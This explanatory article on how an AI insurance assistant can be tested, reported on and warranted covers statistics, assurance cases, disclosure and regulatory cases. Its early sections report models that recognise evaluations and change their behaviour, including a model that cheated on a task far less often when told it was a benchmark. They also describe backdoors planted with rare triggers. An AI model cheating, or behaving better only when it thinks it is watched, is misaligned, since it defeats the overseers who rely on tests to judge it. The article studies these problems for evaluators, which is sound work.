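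Anthropic's latest figures come closer to measuring behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes them from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, not even whether the model behaved better or worse.

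A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

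However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is different from acting on it. It cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and a 2026 study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. It also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. For the insurer, this would make recognition a bigger problem in red teaming than in ordinary questions about hire cars.

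A black-box tester can check whether a model's answers mention being tested. Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model made these remarks so often. But the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes this limitation in its own tests of a new language model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also examined six open models and found internal signals in all of them that separated test prompts from real ones.

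Outside testers' best defence against a model recognising a test is to make the test look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared three measures of test recognition in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In simulated deployments, all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their production levels, much closer than in traditional evaluations. An insurer can do something similar by testing with questions from its own logs, with the spelling mistakes left in.

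### Failures with rare triggers

Some failures depend on an input that almost never appears in a test. Suppose the assistant miscalculates deadlines for policies that began on 29 February. If start dates are spread evenly, that is one policy in 1,461, and a random sample of 300 customers' questions has an 81% chance of including no such policyholder. Yet the assistant would give a wrong deadline to every one of those policyholders who asked for one. A programmer who could read the rule for dates might spot the mistake in minutes.

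An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by training it to misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box methods do not find reliably. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures, does not rule out a backdoor. The limit applies to ordinary questions, which may never contain the trigger, but the attacker can use the trigger at will.

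### Changes behind the product

Test results describe the model that answered on the day of the test. The vendor's supplier may later update that model, or send some questions to a different one.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes June 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5 in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on some tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and included the older model's answers, so its published score blended the two models' results. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

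Whether the insurer's assistant meets its 1% threshold could depend on such a blend. Suppose the main model makes serious errors in 0.8% of answers and the substitute in 4%. If 8% of questions go to the substitute, the product's serious error rate is 0.92 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 4%, or about 1.06%. If the share rises to 20% in a busy month, the rate becomes 1.44%, although neither model has changed.

Artificial Analysis could at least see the substitution. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) points out that Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that limited its help with building advanced language models without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, according to a Wired report that Willison quotes. The restriction would hardly have affected an insurance assistant, but anyone who ran into it would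 have seen a weaker answer and had no way to know why.

Repeating a fixed set of questions may catch a large change to the product but will often miss a small one, so clients also want the contract to require notice of changes.

### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues made the general case against relying on black-box tests in 2024, when most outside auditors of leading AI models had only black-box access. Their central point is that, without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee how a system will answer others. Testers therefore have to choose questions by judgement, and their choices bias the findings. A developer that knows the test can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they can say little about what to repair.

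The paper describes three alternatives. With grey-box access, an auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and retrain it. With what the paper calls outside-the-box access, the auditor sees records of how the developer built, trained and tested the system.

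One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than a large set of conversations without pandering.

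The case against black-box tests is more convincing than the case for white-box ones. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet used them to analyze a large model thoroughly. Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models. To prevent this, they propose that auditors run their tools on the developer's own servers or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors and financial auditors do in other industries.

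Test recognition has since strengthened the case for examining a model's internal state. Anthropic's 43% figure came from internal readings that no outside tester could have taken. Li and colleagues also cite experiments where researchers altered the signals linked to test recognition and saw safety-related behaviour change, which is a direct way to find out whether recognition affects a given model's behaviour.

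Developer records can help too, as recent work by METR, a non-profit that tests leading models before release, shows. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use them to set an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). A small amount of information from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was a roughly on-trend advance. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, with its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In November, METR referred readers of its summary on Mythos 5.2 to a separate assessment based on much more internal information. Such records are only as reliable as the developer is candid, which is a reason to keep testing from outside as well.

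### Is the measured rate a lower bound?

When outside tests miss failures, the true failure rate is higher than the measured one under certain conditions, but not in general. Williams (2026) makes the general claim in *From Process to Evidence*, a July paper on AI tools for lawyers, arguing that black-box measurements are "lower bounds on the actual failure rate" because users can confirm only the failures that are visible in the output.

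Let p be the failure rate in real use and q the rate on the test questions, in the test setting. The scorer catches a share Se of the failures and passes a share Sp of the good answers. On average, the measured rate is

m = Se × q + (1 − Sp) × (1 − q).

If the test matches real use, then q = p. If the scorer also never raises a false alarm, then Sp = 1 and the formula reduces to m = Se × p, which cannot exceed p. Williams is right in that case. The strongest example in the paper is omission. When a legal brief leaves out the controlling precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the research. If reviewers catch 60% of such failures and the true rate is 2%, they will report about 1.2%.

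The error rate in a test can't be treated as a lower bound on the rate in real use when the test questions are harder than the real ones. The insurer's assistant got 3.1% of answers seriously wrong in a test with extra flood questions. The weighted estimate for real use was 1.14%, so treating 3.1% as a lower bound would have overstated the problem almost threefold.

False alarms can have the same effect. The automated judge flagged 3.0% of answers from a product whose true rate was about 2.5%.

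| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| More hard questions than in real use | Too high |
| Scorer flags good answers | Too high |
| Filters switched off that run in production | Too high |
| Scorer misses omissions | Too low |
| Test questions leaked into training | Too low |
| Rare triggers absent from the sample | Too low |
| Model recognises the test | Usually too low, but a model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is at stake |

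Several of these usually apply at once, so the direction of the overall error is often unclear.

Williams's reasoning also conflates two kinds of hidden fault, those in how a product reaches an answer and those in the answer itself. If a product retrieves the wrong document but still answers correctly, that is a sign the next answer may be wrong, but it is not a failure under a claim about wrong answers. The failures that belong in the rate all appear in the output, even if they are hard to notice.

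### Evidence for one use

A client can reply to much of this that it never asked for proof about the model. The insurer wants to know how often its assistant misleads policyholders about their policies. Casper and colleagues are right that no finite test can guarantee the model's behaviour on every possible input, but the insurer's claim is about the rate of misleading answers to one kind of question.

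For that purpose, several of the gaps narrow. Questions from the insurer's own logs are close to real use and unlikely to look like a test, and claims handlers can score the answers for errors that cost policyholders money. Williams is pessimistic about black boxes but also wants evidence specific to the task, the data and the version of the tool.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, builds a method on the same idea. The November proposal starts from the fact that companies that rent a model usually cannot inspect it or its developer. It would therefore concentrate auditing on the application, where harm affects identifiable people and auditors can often measure it. The method has two stages:

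1. A black-box evaluation scans the underlying model for bad behaviour in general, without regard to any industry. Each problem gets a severity score, modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. The score depends on the potential harm and on how hard the behaviour is to provoke.
2. A grey-box evaluation adds knowledge of the particular application, such as its users, the organisation's rules, the known risks and how the product is set up. This turns general severity into an estimate of risk in that setting.

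"Grey-box" here means partial knowledge of the application and its surroundings, which a vendor and an insurer could supply together. This is Pinacho-Davidson's usage; Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view inside the model. Knowledge of the application matters because the risk from a fault depends on how the model is used. Inventing legal citations is a severe fault, but the risk is small in an assistant that only gives office hours.

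Pinacho-Davidson scores behaviour as comparatively less severe if it appears only under deliberate manipulation. This makes sense for accidental harm but less sense for fraud, which is always deliberate.

The client's reply also has limits. Evidence about one use does not show how the assistant will perform if the insurer later lets it settle claims. Tests of the application may also miss a backdoor or a silent change in the underlying model, either of which would affect every product built on that model.

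### What each kind of access adds

For the insurance assistant, further access would come from different companies and answer different questions.

| Access | What the tester could see | What it adds | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and logs, from the vendor | Model version, instructions, filters, retrieved documents, any switch to another model | Why an answer was wrong, and whether the tested setup was the one in use | How the model was trained, and what it does on inputs nobody has sent |
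| Developer records | Training data, internal test results, known faults, changes to the model | Whether test questions leaked, and where to aim further tests | Anything the developer did not record or chose to leave out |
| Model internals | Weights and internal signals, with the ability to alter them | Unspoken test recognition, and better searches for hidden behaviour | Proof that a failure is absent, and how the rest of the product behaves |

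The insurer should ask for configuration and logs first. The vendor already holds most of them and can share them under a confidentiality agreement, whereas the model's developer has little reason to open its model to one of the vendor's customers. They are also the most useful evidence for diagnosing ordinary faults. Claims handlers who could see the retrieved documents could quickly work out whether the fourteen-day hire car came from last year's policy, came from a misread table or had no source.

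## Writing the report and answering the customer

The vendor now has test results, an estimate of the error rate and a list of things the tests could not establish. The insurer has seen none of this, and its procurement team may read only two pages of it. A table of scores would not help the team much, because it would not show why 300 marked answers are a guide to what the assistant will tell next month's policyholders. The vendor should work out that explanation before writing the report.

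### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states its assumptions and any known doubts. The idea comes from safety engineering, where the document is called a safety case. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator in British waters submit a safety case to the regulator. Until then, operators had mostly had to follow detailed rules. In a safety case, they had to explain what could go wrong on their own platform and why their precautions were enough. An assurance case can cover other properties as well as safety, such as security and accuracy.

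AI developers have begun to use the method. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A vendor's case for an insurance assistant can be much smaller. Its main claim, agreed with the insurer, is that fewer than 1% of release 4.2's answers about cover contain a serious or critical error. The argument is that this claim holds if four smaller claims are true.

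| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test questions are like the real ones | 300 questions about cover, drawn at random from a month of logs | Next month's questions will be similar | A storm would bring far more flood questions |
| The marks are right | Two claims handlers marked each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements | The policy documents themselves are correct | Handlers may overlook a missing condition |
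| The tested product is the one on sale | Records of the release, model version, documents and settings | The developer does not change the model unannounced | The vendor cannot see every change |
| The count supports the limit | No serious or critical errors, for an upper limit of 0.99% | Each answer is a separate piece of evidence | Questions about the same document may fail together |

The table shows how easily the claim could fail, which the test result alone would not. The claim passes by a hundredth of a percentage point, and either clustering or serious errors missed by the handlers could reverse that. Clustering could raise the upper limit to about 1.1%. If the handlers also catch only 90% of serious errors, the limit rises to about 1.2%. The vendor can weaken the claim or test more questions. With 600 answers, spread over twice as many documents, and still no serious errors, the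 limit would be about 0.6% even after both adjustments.

### Cases that collect only good news

Critics object that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, which the manufacturer completed in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The British inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The manufacturer had also left many hazards unresolved without making this clear to its customer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because that makes them look for what others have overlooked.

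Supporters of assurance cases reply that the argument should include the doubts. They call a reason to doubt a conclusion a "defeater", a term borrowed from philosophy. A defeater can undermine the claim itself, as when a complaint shows that the assistant promised flood cover to someone who had none. It can undermine a piece of evidence, for example by showing that the handlers knew which release they were marking. It can also undermine the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, as the clustering doubt does. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the claim, or leave the doubt open for the client to see.

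This reply works only if the doubts are serious, because a vendor could easily list ten weak objections and answer them all. The insurer's claims handlers would be better at raising doubts than the vendor's staff, since they know which clauses customers misread and have no product to sell. The case should also include unfavourable results from earlier releases and explain why they no longer apply.

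### What the report has to contain

The Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* in a series by the international network of government institutes. Under this guidance, evaluators should be as transparent as they safely can and give more detail for systems that could do more harm. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose, the method, the system tested, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The first page of the report on the assistant could look like this.

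| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the insurer decide whether to let release 4.2 answer policyholders without human review |
| Configuration | Release 4.2, policy documents of 1 November 2026, all filters on; model version, host and settings in an appendix |
| Data | 1,200 questions in English, drawn at random from one month of logs; about 300 concern cover |
| Scoring | Claims handlers marked every answer on the agreed four-grade severity scale |
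| Results | Material errors: 24 (2.0%; 95% interval 1.35% to 2.96%). Serious or critical errors: 0 (upper limit 0.25% overall, 0.99% for questions about cover) |
| Limitations | No other languages, no hostile users, no month with a major storm |
| Conflicts of interest | The vendor ran the test and paid for it; the handlers work for the insurer |

The report states the test's purpose because a test can be adequate for one decision and useless for another. This test could support a decision to launch the assistant for English-speaking customers, but not a decision to let it settle claims. The AAIMES Network guidance also calls for evaluators to distinguish single-attempt tests from tests in which people rephrase a question hundreds of times to get a forbidden answer. A client who confuses the two could take a low error rate on single attempts as evidence that the assistant resists attackers.

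The report should describe scoring in enough detail for a reader to judge whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. Under the guidance, if an automated judge did the scoring, the report should include the judge's version and prompt, and the extent to which people checked its work. Almost every result should also have a confidence interval. In the guidance's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 is little reason to prefer it.

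That is right for two unrelated tests of 100 questions, but overlapping intervals can mislead a client comparing two releases on the same questions. If release 4.3 corrects 15 of release 4.2's 24 errors and makes only 3 new ones, it is very probably better, even though the intervals overlap (1.35% to 2.96% for 4.2, and 0.57% to 1.74% for 4.3). The report should give the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and the number that changed from right to wrong.

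Conflicts of interest do not disqualify a result. The insurer's handlers are probably the best available markers, and the insurer has good reason to want them to be strict. But readers would want to know if the handlers' department had already announced the launch date.

### Who should see which details

Developers may train later models on test questions published in a report, which would make the next test less reliable. Published attacks also give attackers instructions. The Canadian institute therefore recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer or owner. It would withhold dangerous content, attack methods, and test questions that could end up in training data.

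A commercial client doesn't quite match any of these three groups. The insurer has to make a decision, so it needs more information than the public, but it doesn't need every working attack. The layers could be adapted for the assistant as follows.

| Reader | What to provide | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders and the public | A plain summary of what the vendor tested, the error rates, and how to reach a person | Test questions, attack prompts, personal data |
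| The insurer | The full report, every failed answer and the assurance case | Questions reserved for later tests, exact wording of attacks that still work |
| A regulator or independent practitioner | All the questions, raw replies and attack records, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing that the claim depends on |
| The vendor's engineers | Failed answers and successful attacks, so that they can repair the product | Questions reserved for later tests |

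Someone other than the engineers has to keep the reserved questions, which is easiest if an outside tester wrote them. The institute suggests that impartial third parties keep them. It says how large a share to withhold is still an open question, but thinks the share has to be large because developers can use released questions to generate similar training data.

Confidentiality can also be an excuse for a weak test. Under the guidance, evaluators who withhold a dataset should describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps include invented examples. A vendor could tell the insurer, "We withhold 400 attack prompts. Two testers wrote them over 80 hours, and 11 of the prompts succeeded. Your security team may inspect the prompts at our office." That gives the insurer a good idea of the test without disclosing a working attack.

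### What published results leave out

Published evaluations often lack the details that the Canadian institute asks for. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Its framework for what a good record should contain is based on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, upkeep and publication. The database uses a 28-field version to check how well each benchmark is documented.

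Each score in the database has a path that shows what it measures. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the score is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A vendor's "98%" needs a similar explanation, since it could be a percentage of answers, statements or conversations.

The database also shows whether there is enough information to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it used the same setup. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain one. Where the technical view lists missing settings, the plain view has the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Vendors could usefully write both versions, since an insurer's security team and its board need different amounts of detail.

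Reuel and colleagues found large gaps:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most often this was the maximum length of the reply or the temperature.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in the 28-field schema.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
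- On 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders'.

Some of these figures probably exaggerate how little evaluators publish, because an empty field may mean that the information never reached the database. The median of 10.7% is three fields out of 28. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from the project that supplies much of the documentation, so the median benchmark probably has no card, whatever its makers have published elsewhere. Two fields, one for a link to a preregistered plan and one for whether the benchmark is still maintained, were empty for every benchmark.

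Disagreement between reporting organisations is harder to interpret. Of the 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party differed by that much. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, a client who finds only one published score cannot know whether a second tester would have agreed.

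### Three answers to "How often is it wrong?"

The insurer's head of procurement will not ask for a 28-field record. The question will be "How often is it wrong?", probably in a meeting or a questionnaire, and the vendor should have an agreed answer ready. A salesperson might be tempted to write:

> The assistant is 98% accurate. In expert testing, it gave no seriously wrong answers.

Both sentences have some basis in the test, but a reader would conclude from them that the assistant does not make serious errors. The test cannot show that, because its result is compatible with up to about 100 serious errors a month. The answer also doesn't say which release and language were tested or what "accurate" means. It omits the number of questions too, so a reader couldn't distinguish this test from a weaker one with only 50 questions.

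A cautious lawyer might prefer this:

> All generative AI can make mistakes. We take accuracy very seriously, test every release thoroughly and advise users to check important information.

Nothing here is false, but the same words would fit a product that gets one answer in fifty wrong or one in five. The vendor has measured the error rate but is not sharing it. The advice to check is little help to policyholders, who asked the assistant because they did not know what their policy covers.

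A sound answer is longer:

> We tested release 4.2 on 1,200 questions chosen at random from one month of your policyholders' questions in English. Your claims handlers found material errors in 24 answers, or 2.0%. The true rate for questions like these is probably between 1.3% and 3.0%, which at your current volume would be about 540 to 1,180 wrong answers a month. Each error we found would have lost the policyholder some time or a small amount of money. We found no serious errors, such as a promise of cover that the policy excludes, but we expect that some will occur. For questions about cover, we cannot rule out a serious error rate of around 1 in 100, or about 100 a month. The assistant shows the relevant clause beside each answer about cover and offers to connect the policyholder to your staff. We have not measured how many people use either feature, so we cannot promise that they will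 catch any particular share of errors. These figures do not apply to other languages, deliberate attacks or the weeks after a major storm. We will repeat the test for each new release.

The monthly numbers are more useful to the insurer's risk team than the percentages, because the team can compare them with the number of complaints it could handle or the cost of honouring mistaken promises. A clause on the screen prevents an error only if the policyholder reads and understands it, so the paragraph on safeguards avoids the common vendor mistake of describing a safeguard as if it removed the remaining risk.

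The answer also has a short version for meetings: "About one answer in fifty has an error that wastes someone's time or costs them a little money. We found no serious errors in 1,200 answers, but there could still be up to about a hundred a month." The sales slides, the questionnaire and the contract should all use the same figures, because the insurer's lawyers will eventually notice any differences.

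### When the vendor has not tested for a failure

Suppose the insurer then asks whether the assistant is as accurate in Spanish, and the vendor has tested it only in English. Saying that the underlying model "supports more than fifty languages and leads multilingual benchmarks" would not answer the question, because the product's accuracy also depends on its search component. That component might match Spanish questions poorly to English policy documents, however well the model writes Spanish.

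"We have had no complaints about Spanish" is also weak evidence, although it sounds more relevant. If the assistant gave 30 wrong answers in Spanish in a month, and each person affected had a one in fifty chance of complaining, there would be a 55% chance of no complaints. Many policyholders would not find out that the answer was wrong until they made a claim.

A better reply admits the gap and proposes what to do about it:

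> We have not tested the assistant in Spanish, so we cannot give you an error rate. The English results do not apply, because the search has to match Spanish questions to English documents. We recommend sending Spanish questions to your staff for now, and we can set the assistant to do that. By the end of January we will test 600 Spanish questions from your call transcripts. Spanish-speaking claims handlers will mark the answers, and we will send you the results whatever they are.

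This answer may lose the sale to a competitor who claims to have no problems. But the insurer can ask the competitor the same question and request to see its Spanish test, and the vendor's answer gives the insurer a way to launch in English without waiting. The vendor should add the gap to the assurance case so that the next client can learn about it without asking.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patient data for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals sent it patient data in real time, and Fierce Healthcare reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients by September 2024. If the advertised rate is per summary, no more than about 54 of them should have contained a severe error.

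The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. That law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The state and the company instead negotiated an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise that they filed in court in late August 2024 (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024). Pieces paid no penalty and denied any wrongdoing.

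The two sides then described the agreement very differently. The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced in a press release that the investigation had found deceptive claims that put the public interest at risk, and that the metrics were "likely inaccurate". Pieces replied that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and concerns only how it reported hallucination rates (statement reproduced in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, 2024). The company stood by its rate and said that there was no industry-wide scale for the severity of such errors, and that it had spent several years developing one.

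Pieces was right that grading errors by severity is useful, because some errors in a patient summary matter much more than others. But a company that writes its own scale can lower its "severe" rate by narrowing the definition. If the insurance vendor decided that a falsely promised hire car was only a moderate error, its severe error rate would fall without any change to the assistant. So the hospitals needed to see Pieces's scale to interpret its rate.

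The terms of the agreement deal with this by making Pieces explain any metric it advertises, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or how it tests and monitors them, or conceal financial ties to people who endorse them. Its customers must also receive documentation that covers:

- the type of data or models behind the product
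- its intended purpose
- its known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely

WilmerHale calls the ban on misrepresentation permanent, but Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) describes the obligations as lasting five years. Pieces also says the agreement ends after five years, and that the state can rescind it after one. Rangel expects periodic monitoring by the state until 2029.

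No court decided whether the advertised rate was true, and neither side published a corrected one, so the case is a poor guide to how much testing would have been enough. The agreement does not require the 300,000 or so error-free cases that would support the rate, but if Pieces uses the rate again without an auditor's support, it has to describe how it arrived at that number.

### The Federal Trade Commission and accuracy claims

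The complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, concerns the evidence behind an accuracy claim. Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint, the company neither built the underlying model nor tested its own product under the conditions in which customers would use it. Students in Norway had trained the model on abstracts of academic papers for an undergraduate thesis, and the 98.3% was their result on academic text.

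Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best published accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. The students had published these figures alongside the better result. Workado treated a test of the model as a test of the product, and applied a result for one kind of text to another.

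The FTC was also careless with the numbers. When it announced the proposed order in April 2025, it gave the tool's accuracy on general content as 53% and called it no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. The FTC should have used the correct metric, though the tool was still much worse than advertised.

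The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from claiming that its detection tools are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. Each violation of such an order could cost up to $53,088.

The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024) warns companies that testing after they make a claim is not enough. If the insurance vendor advertised "fewer than 1% serious errors" in October and finished its test in November, it would have had no basis for the claim when it made it, even if the test later supported it.

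The guidance followed a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. The order lets IntelliVision make such claims only if competent and reliable testing supports them. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the order defines this as testing done objectively by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable.

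For generative AI, experts do not yet agree on many of those methods. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard of evidence for AI performance claims as still developing, though it will probably require information about both training and testing. A vendor cannot be sure its test would satisfy the FTC, but with a dated claim, a random sample and a full record of the marks, it would be in a much better position than Workado.

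The FTC's approach has narrowed under the Trump administration. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr in December 2025. Rytr's writing tool could produce fake reviews, but the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. The FTC still pursues false claims about what AI products can do, including claims made to business customers. A proposed order against Air AI, which the agency accused of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses, includes an $18 million judgment. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" advertising service. The firms had claimed that the service used conversations picked up by smart devices, but according to the agency they were reselling email lists.

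Under the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026, as DiResta summarises it, wrong outputs do not by themselves make a company's conduct deceptive, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. Most of the statement concerns companies that steer answers away from accuracy without telling users. To change what users expect, a company would have to disclose the steering prominently, not in the terms of service. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection has little force against the point about error rates, since the FTC can check whether an advertised rate matches the company's tests without deciding which political or historical claims are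 true.

### When a test result becomes a warranty

A regulator can act against a false claim even if the claim isn't in the contract. A client that wants compensation usually needs a warranty, which is a contractual promise that a statement is true. An advertisement can sometimes create one. Under the sales law of nearly every US state, a factual statement about goods is a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if nobody calls it a warranty. But courts do not always apply that law to software services, and many contracts exclude the seller's earlier statements. An insurer that relies on the vendor's test report should have it attached to the contract.

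The wording then needs care, because a warranty based on past test results usually covers future performance. Suppose the vendor found a 2.0% rate of material errors and promises that the rate will not exceed 2%. A year later, the insurer repeats the test with 1,200 new questions. Even if the true rate is still exactly 2%, there is about a 45% chance of more than 24 errors, which would make the vendor appear to have broken its promise.

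A higher limit, such as 3%, allows for some chance variation, but the contract must still define what counts as a breach. In a test of 1,200 answers, the result can be interpreted as follows.

| Material errors found | What the 95% interval shows |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | The true rate is below 3% |
| 25 to 47 | The true rate could be above or below 3% |
| 48 or more | The true rate is above 3% |

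If the insurer has to prove a breach, it must find at least 48 errors, and a product with a true error rate of 3.5% would usually pass. If the vendor has to prove that it kept its promise, 25 errors are enough to put it in breach, and a product with a true error rate of 2.5% would usually fail. A fair compromise is to require a larger test whenever the first finds between 25 and 47 errors. The contract should also fix how to choose the questions, who marks the answers and who pays for the test, to prevent disputes about the test itself.

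The vendor will want to limit the warranty to the tested release and to errors it could have prevented. It should not have to pay for an error caused by the insurer uploading the wrong policy document. The insurer will want the warranty to survive updates, since a promise about release 4.2 is worth little once the vendor has replaced that release. One solution is for the vendor to repeat the test on each major release and renew the warranty only if the release passes. If it fails, the insurer can keep the old version for a time or end the contract.

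The remedy matters as much as the threshold. Many software contracts offer only a credit against future fees and cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's payments. A single homeowner who went without flood cover because of a wrong answer could lose more than that. The insurer may want a higher cap for serious errors, and the vendor's own insurer will probably ask to see the test results before covering those errors.

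The insurer still has the same obligations to its policyholders. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An insurer in the same position would have to compensate the policyholder first and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

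## Transparency reports and formal attestation

Along with its own test results, the vendor will probably send the insurer documents from other companies. The developer of the underlying model may have published a report on how it built and tested the model, and an accounting firm may have signed a report about the vendor. The developer is describing its own work, while the accounting firm has examined another company's and has to answer for its conclusion. A busy procurement team could miss this difference because both reports look official.

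### Model cards, system cards and company reports

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a page or two accompanying a trained model that would describe its intended uses, data, performance and limits. They wanted separate results for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor performance for one group. One of their example cards gave error rates by age and gender for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

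A system card also covers the safeguards the developer adds to the model, such as filters and usage rules. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 helped establish the format. It described how more than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from early versions, and what the company changed before launch. Some system cards now run to more than a hundred pages.

One company's model card may cover the same topics as another's system card, so the names don't reliably indicate the contents. The "system" in a system card is the developer's own set-up. The insurer's assistant has different instructions, filters and documents, so no developer's card describes it.

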